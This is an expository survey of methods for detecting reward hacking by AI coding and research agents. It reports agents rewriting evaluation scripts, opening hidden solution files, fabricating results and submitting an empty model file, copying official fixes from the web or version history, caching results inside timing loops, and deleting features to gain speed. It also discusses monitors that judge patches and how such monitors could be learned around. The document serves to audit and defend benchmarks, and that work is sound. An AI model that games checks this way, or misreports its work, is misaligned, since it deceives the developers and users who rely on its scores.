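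### Scores from a clean copy of the evaluator

An agent can also inflate a score by changing the program that calculates it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three tasks, on credit risk, image recognition and sentence sentiment. The evaluation script was in the same folder as the training code. The researchers compared the score from the agent's version of the script with that from an untouched copy on the same test data.

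The first trials used a scripted attacker that rewrote the evaluation script and read the test data during training. Both attacks worked in every episode when the folder was unprotected. Scoring with an untouched copy of the evaluation script defeated the rewrite but did not stop the attacker from reading the test data. Blocking the test files during training prevented the reading but not the rewrite, so stopping both attacks required both measures.

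Comparing scores can reveal a changed script, but not a model trained on the test answers, because such a model gets the same high score from the untouched copy. Atinafu and Cohen therefore also logged which files the training program opened. Their log can miss files opened by a separate program that the agent starts.

Without a scripted attack, the agents tried to change the evaluation script in half of the episodes and never read the test data during training. Any change to the script counted as an attempt. The agents used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-7B, both small, old models, so this rate is weak evidence about current agents. The rate was exactly 50% for both models, and each model ran two kinds of agent equally often, so one kind may have changed the script every time and the other never.

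The detector raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes, but this was an easy test because the control agent made no changes. An honest agent that fixed a bug in the evaluation script would have been a harder test. Even without changes, the two scores differed in 11 of the 240 control episodes in the unprotected folder. Atinafu and Cohen classified these as inconclusive because there was no other evidence of tampering. If they had treated any difference as hacking, the false-alarm rate in that setting would have been 4.6%.

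### Shortcuts that leave no gap

Suppose a shortcut adds d₁ points to the first score and d₂ points to the second. Apart from chance and differences in difficulty, the gap between the two scores is then

gap = d₁ − d₂

If the shortcut works equally well in both settings, the gap is zero no matter how much the shortcut inflates the scores. For an entity lookup in *BAITBENCH*, d₂ is zero or negative because the held-out entities are new. If the held-out set had contained the training entities, the lookup would have worked there too, and the two scores would have matched.

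In one case from Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report how well it performed. It read the submission checker and saw that it required only three numbers and a model file, so it made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The submission passed the visible checks, but recalculating the results on hidden data showed that the numbers were made up.

The other is the run in which o3 copied its answers from a grading file. The hidden grader calculated the correct answers independently and accepted the submission because its answers matched. Only the record of opened files showed that o3 had copied them.

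Hidden tests have the same limitation on SWE-bench. A patch copied from the official fix is a general solution, so it should pass both the original tests and new tests of the same bug.

### Tasks that make hacking verifiable

Another approach is to design tasks in which a passing score reveals a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, changed the tests for coding tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench. According to Gabor and colleagues, the new tests were wrong or contradicted each other. An agent that follows the task description must fail them, so any pass violates the specification and can be identified without a judge.

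It is less clear that every such pass is bad behaviour. In many of the reported cases, the agent corrected a faulty test, which a user might have welcomed even though the agent had been told not to change the tests. The method also misses agents that try to cheat and fail. In *EvilGenie*, two of Claude's three hacks on clear problems did not pass even the visible tests, so the method would not have counted them.

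Impossible tasks also produce no honest passes, so estimating how often a detector wrongly flags honest passes requires tasks that an agent can solve legitimately.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks solvable and built the detection into the environment. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games and planted four kinds of hack. An agent could read a hidden file containing the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions, or insert text into what the opponent saw. A fixed rule returns 1 for each action that triggers a planted hack and 0 for any other action.

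The researchers tested 12 models on five sequences of three games in each environment. On average, models triggered a hack in 17.2% of sequences, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average was 34.8% for the bugs, 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for the hidden solutions and 3.8% for changing what the opponent saw.

The rule reliably detects that an agent opened the solution file, but not why. It therefore flags even an agent that was only exploring and then solved the game by itself, which would not count as reward hacking under Shao and colleagues' definition.

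An agent can also trigger some of the bugs by mistake. The altered version of Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. A weak player could do that without reading the code. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini never triggered any of the three file-based hacks, but they triggered a bug in 36% and 40% of sequences, respectively. They may have been willing to exploit only bugs, or some of these cases may have been accidents.

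Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think that many hacks were deliberate. In some reasoning traces, models acknowledged the rules before breaking them. In longer sequences of the word game Wordle, a model that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again.

### From planted shortcuts to ordinary benchmarks

The share of agents that take a planted shortcut doesn't show how often agents hack ordinary benchmarks. *BAITBENCH* first tested agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which agents improve the training of a small language model. No run showed clear cheating, even when the agents were put under pressure or given unattainable targets. The paper then introduced tasks with a similar working loop and planted shortcuts, and agents hacked more than half of the runs.

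Even within one benchmark, how often a model uses one shortcut doesn't reliably predict how often it will use another. In the games, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sequences but changed what the opponent saw in 5.7%. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but triggered a planted bug in 28% of sequences. A model that rarely opens planted solution files may therefore still exploit a flaw in the scoring.

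Agents also tend to hack more when solving a task honestly is harder. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps and found that hacking generally increased with each step. Thaman copied the layout of common evaluation harnesses instead of planting extra exploits. When he made the honest work harder without changing the available shortcuts, the hacking rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hacking rates measured on easy tasks may therefore be too low for a benchmark's hardest tasks, which a new record often depends on.

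Detection rates are also hard to transfer from one kind of task to another. Gabor and colleagues report that the LLM judges in *ImpossibleBench* did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench problems, and they expect hacks to be harder to recognise in large programs with complex goals. The false-alarm rate on long coding tasks is therefore probably higher than the 1% found on short contest solutions.

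Exploits that nobody anticipated are the hardest to detect. The rules in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* flag only the four planted kinds, so they would miss an agent that exploited an accidental bug in one of the games. LLM judges can notice unfamiliar exploits, but these trials tested how often they miss hacks mainly on ones that the researchers had expected or that another detector had already found.

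## Scoring the same work by several measures

An auditor may be able to detect an exploit that nobody anticipated if it raises the score without improving the work. The auditor scores the same work again by a measure that the agent had no reason to optimise, such as memory use or a reviewer's grade for readability. If the benchmark score rises while this independent measure stays flat or falls, the gain is suspect. Unlike hidden tests, which repeat the benchmark's own check on new inputs, this method assesses a different property of the work.

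### Proxy reward and gold reward

The idea comes from research on reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer and then use to improve a language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The study trained proxy reward models to imitate the gold model's ratings, optimised a language model against one proxy, and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward had peaked and started to fall.

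They measured progress by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which describes how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A simple curve then fits the gold reward:

gold reward = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model, and the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). When the researchers fitted the same formula to the proxy reward, β was much smaller, so the proxy goes on rising for longer. Suppose that α is 1 for both rewards, and that β is 0.2 for the gold reward and 0.05 for the proxy:

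| Distance d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 2.19 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 0.80 |

The proxy reward is more than three times as high at a distance of 4 as at a distance of 1, but the gold reward is the same at both. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the range in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In this example, that range begins at a distance of 2.5. Between 1 and 2.5, the proxy reward rises by 1.24 and the gold reward by only 0.45, so the proxy already overstates the gain before overoptimisation begins. An auditor who waits for the independent measure to fall will miss gains that are partly real and partly inflated.

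*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents and recommends watching how the score relates to independently measured quality instead of watching the score rise. This is harder with agents because a benchmark auditor can compare the score only with other imperfect measures, whereas the gold reward in the reward-model experiment was correct by definition.

### Looking for unusual behaviour

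Sometimes there is no second score. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) considered simulated traffic control and COVID response, two applications where people may rarely or never observe the true reward. The paper framed detecting reward hacking as an anomaly-detection problem. A detector receives one trusted policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) and several unknown ones, and must classify each unknown policy as acceptable or problematic without access to its true reward.

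The trusted policy was a small or medium-sized model, because smaller models had earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. To label the others, the researchers averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 runs. One researcher then judged each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous compared with the rest, and the benchmark left out the ambiguous ones. Leaving them out makes the problem easier than a real audit, where nobody can remove the borderline cases in advance.

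This kind of detector could also raise false alarms for better agents, because a larger model that has found a better strategy will behave differently from a small trusted model, just as one that hacks will. The same applies to language-model agents if an auditor compares a new agent's transcripts with those of an older, trusted one.

### Three statistics

An auditor who has a second score can calculate its correlation with the benchmark score over a fixed set of tasks and repeat this for each new agent. If an agent earns high benchmark scores for poor work, the correlation should fall. With 50 tasks and two independent sets of results, a correlation of 0.80 has to drop below about 0.60 for the change to be significant at the 5% level.

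This statistic misses an exploit that adds the same amount to every score, because the differences between task scores stay the same. It can also fall without any hacking. Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the benchmark adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between score and quality is 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. If a better agent does well on almost every task, and the standard deviation of its quality is only 4, the correlation drops to 0.62.

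Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, proposed two other statistics that compare each case with a baseline:

Joint Domination Rate = cases that improve on every measure / all cases

Joint Collapse Rate = cases that get worse on every measure / all cases

Suppose a new agent and an old one each try to speed up the same 100 programs. The benchmark scores speed, and reviewers grade robustness and readability. The table shows the new agent's score minus the old agent's, in points.

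| Programs | Speed | Robustness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | +20 | +20 |
| 35 | +30 | −4 | +1 |
| 35 | +30 | +1 | −4 |
| 10 | +40 | −6 | −6 |
| Average of all 100 | +27 | +2.35 | +2.35 |

All three averages rise, but the Joint Domination Rate is only 20%, and the other 80 programs got worse on at least one measure. The averages alone would suggest a broader improvement than there was. The largest speed gains came with the largest losses in quality.

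The Joint Collapse Rate is zero in this example, even though ten programs got worse on both quality measures, because all of them became faster. More generally, if 90% of cases improve on the score the agent optimised, at most 10% can get worse on every measure, however bad the work is. An auditor looking for hacking should therefore calculate the rate without the optimised score. For the two quality measures alone, the rate is 10%.

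The domination rate also needs a baseline. If speed always rose and each quality grade was equally likely to rise or fall, 25% of programs would improve on all three measures when the two grades moved independently, and 50% when they always moved together. The auditor can estimate the rate that chance alone produces by comparing two runs of the old agent.

### Joint rates for generated images

Ba and colleagues tested these rates on image generation, not on agents. They trained an image generator with four automatic measures. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its description, predicted people's preferences correctly 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%.

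After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Although ICT and HP were the two best predictors of human preference, an auditor who checked the gain only against ICT would have accepted it, while one who used HP would have flagged it.

The next table compares images from each trained generator with images from the original generator. The expected share is the proportion of images that would improve on all four measures if the measures were independent, calculated by multiplying the four win rates.

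| Training | Better on the measure trained on | Better on all four | Expected if unrelated | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 52.6% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| ICT only | 57.0% | 7.7% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| HPS only | 88.3% | 8.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| HP only | 90.3% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 56.4% (ICT), 85.2% (HP) | 17.1% | 12.9% | 2.4% |

Training on HPS alone raised the HPS score of 88.3% of images, but only 8.0% improved on all four measures. The averages would not have shown this. The same generator's collapse rate was 3.1%, lower than for CLIP or ICT, probably because including the optimised score limits how high the rate can go. Most of the differences in the domination rate also follow from the separate win rates, so this joint rate adds less information than it might appear to.

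The joint rates didn't always match human preferences either. Annotators preferred images from Ba and colleagues' method to those from HP-only training in 61.3% of comparisons, and to those from a weighted mix of all four measures in 79.6%. This suggests that the mix produced worse images than HP-only training, but their domination rates were almost the same (13.4% and 13.7%). The rates based only on ICT and HP differed more, at 28.3% and 36.2%. The human comparisons used a different set of prompts, which may account for some of the mismatch.

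Neither rate has a reported false-alarm or miss rate as a detector of reward hacking, even for images, and their error rates for AI agents are unknown.

### Faster code that may not be better

Benchmarks that ask agents to speed up software come closest to testing the idea on agents, because a patch can be fast without being an improvement. *GSO* (2025) has 105 such tasks, based on real programs. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speedup from an expert's patch.

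GSO's developers later added HackDetector, which uses GPT-5 as an LLM judge. GPT-5 receives the tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and criteria for telling an improvement from an exploit. It gives several independent verdicts, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. This adds another measure of the same patch, alongside correctness and speed.

On average, HackDetector classified 30% of a model's attempts as hacks, but this includes attempts that failed the correctness tests. Hacks that passed those tests made up 18% of attempts overall, and up to 30% for reasoning models such as o3. Most of these hacks were too slow to meet the 95% requirement. The remaining hacks made up only 1% to 5% of attempts, or about one to five of the 105 tasks, but when the developers adjusted the scores for them, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

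In one case, Gemini sped up Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, by deleting the code that registers certain data types. Users could then no longer save objects of those types with Python's standard tool. The correctness tests didn't cover this, so the patch passed. A separate measure of how many existing features still worked could have exposed the loss.

In a more debatable case, GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers to all 65,536 possible inputs. The outputs should be correct, so further correctness tests would probably not expose the patch. GSO's developers count it as a hack because it speeds up only the case that some tests use, while the expert improved the function itself. But lookup tables are an ordinary optimisation technique, and a different reviewer might have accepted it as clumsy but legitimate.

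The developers checked hundreds of detected hacks by hand while tuning HackDetector, but they did not publish a false-alarm rate or a miss rate.

*PerfAgent* (2026) combined HackDetector with a detector from SWE-fficiency, another benchmark for faster code. SWE-fficiency's detector looks for programs that inspect how they were called and behave differently when they are being timed. Used alone, it missed the most common hack, storing results inside the timing loop. Suppose a function takes 10 milliseconds and the benchmark calls it 100 times with the same input. A program that stores the first result finishes in little more than 10 milliseconds instead of one second. The benchmark records a speedup of almost 100 times, but someone who calls the function once gains nothing.

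HackDetector was better at catching stored results, while SWE-fficiency's detector caught programs that switched behaviour under timing. Since the two detectors miss at least some different hacks, using both should catch more than using either alone. An auditor could also time a single call on new input. If a program only stores results, that time would stay the same as the benchmark's speedup rose.

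Two measures of the same submission can disagree for innocent reasons. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scored code with an ordinary evaluator that has known loopholes and with a stricter one. Because the strict evaluator might reject a submission for reasons unrelated to hacking, a submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it passed the ordinary evaluator, failed the strict one, and contained one of three known tricks. These were manipulating the exit code that the evaluator uses to check whether the tests passed, creating objects that compare as equal to anything, and adding hooks that change how the test software runs.

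Finding a trick in the code is not enough either, since the trick may never run, or the solution may be correct without it. Requiring all the conditions should reduce false alarms, but the rule can't confirm a hack that uses an unknown trick. For such a hack, the auditor has only the gap between the two scores.

### Evaluator stress tests

The highest performance claims for a general detector come from work on evaluator stress tests. These tests change something that should not affect quality, such as an answer's formatting, and check whether the score changes. If it does, part of the score may reflect a weakness in the evaluator. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025; last revised January 2026) reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in reinforcement learning, meaning that 78.4% of the detector's flags were correct and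 it missed 18.3% of the hacks.

It is unclear what these figures measure. The first version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), reports exactly the same precision and recall for a combination of six detectors, none of which is a stress test. One detector flags a fall of more than 0.5 in the correlation between proxy and true reward, measured over 50 time steps. Another compares the ratio of the two rewards with its normal value.

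According to the first version, the figures come from 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, who agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.847). The researchers chose the detection thresholds by cross-validation on the same episodes. Cross-validation limits the bias from reusing those episodes, but labels from a separate set would have been stronger evidence. The experts may also have relied on the same difference between proxy and true reward that some of the detectors measure. If so, those detectors had an advantage that they would lose wherever the true reward is unknown.

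The paper also describes the 2,156 episodes inconsistently. It uses them to calculate precision and recall, which requires both hacked and honest episodes, but elsewhere describes all of them as non-hacking. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels, so the researchers counted an episode as hacked if at least three of the six detectors agreed. They acknowledge that this is circular and leave those episodes out of the accuracy figures.

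Even if the detector's reported precision of 78.4% is correct, its precision would be much lower where hacking is rarer than in the labelled episodes. If 20% of the labelled episodes were hacked, the detector's false-alarm rate was 5.6%. Where only 2% of episodes were hacked, about 23% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The episodes came from video games, simulated robots and small navigation tasks, so these error rates can't be applied to language-model agents that write code or browse the web.

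### Trade-offs and noise

Good work often improves one property at the expense of another. For example, a program may run faster because it keeps more data in memory. *GSO* acknowledges that its speed score doesn't capture memory use, maintainability or how natural the code looks. An honest agent that was asked only for speed could therefore produce the same pattern as the 100 programs in the example.

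An auditor can reduce these false alarms by deciding before the test how much each measure may worsen. If users would accept 10% more memory use for a program that runs twice as fast, a 5% increase isn't suspicious. The acceptable loss might be zero for a feature that stops working. Setting the limits afterwards makes it easy to excuse a favoured agent or condemn a suspected one.

Testing more measures increases the risk of a false alarm, just as testing more models does. Correcting for the number of measures makes real losses harder to detect.

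The independent measure may also miss a real improvement. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges' scores for agent transcripts with the actual task outcomes. On WebShop, a simulated shopping benchmark with partial credit, the judges' scores had rank correlations of only 0.37 and 0.41 with the true reward. If the relationship were linear and that strong, work one standard deviation better would score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on average, so a small but real gain could easily go undetected.

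### Measures that share a flaw

Two measures can also rise together because they share a bias. Quinn and colleagues describe transcripts in which an agent confirms in polished language a booking that has failed. Any judge influenced by fluent writing will score such a run too highly. On a customer-service benchmark, a generic judge passed failed runs at a rate of 17.3%. Instructions developed from runs with known outcomes reduced this to 11.5%, but the difference comes from only three runs and could easily be chance. The same small model served as both agent and judge in these experiments, and models are known to favour their own writing.

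The number of measures therefore says little about how much independent evidence there is. Suppose that k measures are equally noisy and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent measures:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Five grades whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent grades. The AgentLens quality index for coding agents has six measures but comes mostly from an LLM judge's grades, so it may provide much less evidence than six independent measures would. A measure from a different source, such as a count of broken features or the time a person needs to review the patch, would probably add more information than another grade from the same judge.

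### When the second measure becomes a target

A measure is most useful to an auditor while nobody is optimising for it. GSO's leaderboard can now show scores adjusted for HackDetector's verdicts, which gives developers a reason to train agents whose patches pass it. The adjusted scores would rise whether those agents really hacked less or had learned to write hacks that GPT-5 doesn't recognise.

Keeping a measure out of training may not be enough to keep it reliable. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments with LLM monitors and deception probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Training a model against either one sometimes made the other less reliable, even though the other was not used in training. An auditor who relies on a held-out measure would need to check it again after each round of training, for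 example by having people grade a fresh sample of the new agent's work.

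## Rerunning benchmarks with the shortcuts closed

To test whether an agent gains from a particular shortcut, such as finding the official fix online, an auditor can run the same agent on the same tasks with the shortcut open and with it closed. If everything else stays the same, a score difference too large to be explained by chance must come from the change in access.

Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, used this approach on models with search tools. According to NIST, the company caught the models looking up benchmark answers, and blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%.

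The runs with the shortcuts open and closed need the same harness, so a score that someone else reported is a poor substitute for either. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid version histories and blocked GitHub, where software projects publish their code, before testing GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a score of 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness, 3.0 points below OpenAI's own figure. But GPT-5.4 scored only 50.5% in a plain terminal harness, so changing the harness moved the score by 4.2 points, more than the gap between CAIS's Codex result and OpenAI's figure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's runs, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

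### The tasks whose result changed

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks under each condition:

| | Solved with the shortcut closed | Failed with the shortcut closed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the shortcut open | 60 | 14 |
| Failed with the shortcut open | 4 | 22 |

The score drops from 74% to 64%. McNemar's test uses only the 18 tasks whose result changed, because the other 82 don't show which condition is better. Under its null hypothesis, the shortcut makes no difference to the agent's chance of success, so each changed task was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 in 18 flips is 3.1%. An auditor who treated the two scores as coming from different sets of tasks would get a p-value of about 13% and could miss the effect.

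For larger numbers, a normal approximation works well:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of tasks solved only with the shortcut open, and c is the number solved only with it closed. Run-to-run noise adds to both b and c, which makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't favour either direction.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites another group's rerun with b = 186 and c = 15. That gives a z of about 12, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

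The test can't confirm a shortcut that decides only a handful of tasks. If five tasks change, all in the same direction, the p-value is 6.3%. It takes at least six to get below 5%, and more if noise changes some tasks the other way.

### Cursor's study

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) compared scores in Cursor's standard harness with those in a stricter one. The strict harness deletes the project's version history before the agent starts and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks internet access except to a list of sites from which the agent can install software packages.

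On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (Max) fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than 1 point.

Jain doesn't say how many tasks changed in each direction, but the totals are enough to rule out chance for the two large drops, assuming one attempt per task. Opus 4.8 Max went from about 637 solved tasks to about 534, a net loss of 103. It had failed only 94 tasks in the standard harness, so at most 94 could have changed from failure to success. Even if all 94 did, b would be 197 and z would be 103/√291, or about 6. For Composer 2.5, which lost about 151 tasks, z is at least 6.6.

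Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its Composer 2.5 competes with the other models in the study, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result Cursor would not want to exaggerate.

The size of the drops also depends on Cursor's setup. Cursor used copies of the task environments made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed future version history. Agents also tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

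### More lookups than lost tasks

Cursor also had a language model review the transcripts of all 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model was given the problem statement and the full transcript, but not whether the attempt had passed. According to this review, the agent had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web in 57% of attempts, and had searched the version history for the fix in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts (about 401 of 637).

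Yet closing both routes cost the agent only about 103 tasks, a quarter of 401. Apart from noise, the drop in score is

drop = h × (1 − s) + loss of legitimate help

where h is the share of all tasks that the agent solved with a retrieved fix, and s is the share of those that it could also have solved without retrieving one. Here h is 401/731, or 54.9%. If the agent lost no legitimate help, a drop of 14.1 points implies that s is about 74%. In other words, the agent could have solved roughly three quarters of these tasks without looking up the answer.

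The drop in score therefore greatly understates how often the agent looked up answers. It better indicates how much of the score depended on those lookups. But the agent may have solved some tasks with the shortcuts closed by using fixes it remembered from training.

Jain reports no error rates for the auditor, and LLM judges in controlled trials varied widely in accuracy. But the auditor would have to be very unreliable to change the overall finding. If it wrongly flagged 15% of honest successes, the true share of successes with a retrieved fix would still be about 56%, or higher if the auditor also missed some lookups.

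Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, found a similar pattern on the same benchmark. An unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved 237 of those tasks again, a loss of 32%. Some of that loss is probably noise, because tasks chosen for having been solved will include some that the model solved by luck and would fail on a second attempt even with GitHub available.

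The drop can almost disappear when an agent can solve nearly every task without the shortcuts. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, leaving 642. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of the 642 attempts and downloaded the task's own project in 25. With the network closed, it solved all but four tasks, or 99.4%. Opening the network could therefore raise its score by at most 0.6 points, even though it tried to use outside code in about 5% of attempts.

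### What an innocent drop looks like

Blocking web access also removes help that a programmer could legitimately use. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes agents installing packages, reading documentation and using a public database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges. Bug reports can also contain links, and *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), which bans web access during coding tests, acknowledges that the ban may prevent an agent from seeing an image or discussion that explains the bug.

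Cursor's strict harness removes all version history, including history an agent could use legitimately, such as to find out why someone wrote a line of code. An agent that scores lower under it may have lost access to the answer or just to useful information. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a narrower restriction that removes only the history from after the bug report, where the fix would be. A lower score under that restriction is stronger evidence that the agent had been looking up answers.

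Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark in several programming languages, include many smaller drops. The table gives a selection.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.8, medium | 81.87% | 77.84% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
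| GPT-5.4, high | 76.80% | 73.30% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 77.30% | 74.70% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.30% | 74.20% | 1.1 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The five GPT results fell by 1.1 to 3.8 points, averaging 2.9. A single drop of this size could easily be chance. On 300 tasks, for example, 3 points is 9 tasks. If noise alone changes the result of 30 tasks between runs, the standard error of the difference is √30, or about 5.5 tasks, so a loss of 9 is not significant. But all 18 combinations of model and effort setting in Cursor's full results scored lower in the strict harness, which would be extremely unlikely if the strict harness had no effect.

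A small drop that is similar across models could come from losing documentation or other legitimate help. If the strict harness normally lowered scores by 2.9 points, about 6 of the 9.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost would need another explanation. But the normal drop may differ between models. Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing, while a newer model might be better at finding both useful documentation and answers. The GPT models may also have looked up some fixes, and Jain published no transcript audit for them.

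A harness change unrelated to the shortcut can also have a much larger effect. When Dan and colleagues ran the open-weight model Inkling in several harnesses with the same network restrictions, its score varied by up to 7.5 points, as much as Composer 2.5 lost on SWE-bench Multilingual. The two harnesses in a rerun should therefore differ only in access to the shortcut.

An auditor could estimate how much of the drop comes from losing legitimate uses of the web by repeating the comparison on private tasks whose answers are not online. Suppose an agent loses 14 points on public tasks when the web is closed and 3 points on similar private tasks. The 11-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of answer lookup. It would be noisier than either drop alone, and it would be biased if the private tasks needed less documentation.

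Transcripts can also help explain why scores fall when an agent loses web access. If the agent mainly loses answers, most of the tasks it no longer solves should be ones where it had retrieved a fix. Losing documentation should also affect tasks where it had not retrieved a fix. Cursor had the data for this comparison, but Jain reports only the totals.

### Independent reruns

Several other groups have found inflated scores on SWE-bench Pro, though none repeated Cursor's exact comparison. The rerun cited by Dan and colleagues, from the SWE-Bench Pro Verified project, blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files. One model solved a net 171 fewer tasks under those conditions, a bigger loss than either of Cursor's large drops.

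Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) tested a narrower change in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They removed only future version history from the public SWE-bench Pro environments. Opus 4.6 fell the most, by 6.9 points (from 57.45% to 50.58%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.3. The change removes little legitimate help because it leaves earlier history in place, so an innocent explanation for these drops is less likely. The result is also a reason to doubt that the small GPT drops in Cursor's study were entirely innocent.

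The result for Opus 4.6 conflicts with Cursor's, since Cursor closed both the web and the version history and found a change of less than 1 point. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models a target for tool use, such as at least 50 calls, which might have led them to explore the version history more thoroughly, much as Cursor's agents hacked more when told to keep going. Neither study tested this explanation.

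The problem also occurs outside bug fixing. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found agents copying code from the original public projects when they had network access during game-programming tasks. All of the benchmark's official scores come from runs without that access.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with a different set of tasks after finding that some models had copied fixes from the version history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Because the tasks also changed, the change in ranking can't be attributed to the copying alone.

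### CAISI's transcript reviews

Reruns help little when cheating affects only a few tasks, but a reviewer may still find the cheating in the transcripts. CAISI published a search of its old evaluation logs in late 2025. The table breaks down the cheating rates that Hamin and Edelman reported, which are lower bounds.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Found a walkthrough or the secret answer online | 0.3% | GPT-5, o3 |
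| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% | o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Fitted code to the tests or disabled a check | 0.2% | o4-mini |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, 15 hacking tasks | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same loopholes in certain tasks, so the high rate there may reflect a few badly protected tasks as much as the models' tendency to cheat.

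Only two attempts on SWE-bench Verified succeeded by looking up code, and both were by o3. Blocking web access would have lowered o3's score by at most 0.4 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5 when two tasks change in the same direction. Reading those two transcripts would be more informative than any practical number of reruns.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. NIST reports that all 14 models in its Cybench results tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task, though none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files on at least one task, but the harness restored those files before scoring.

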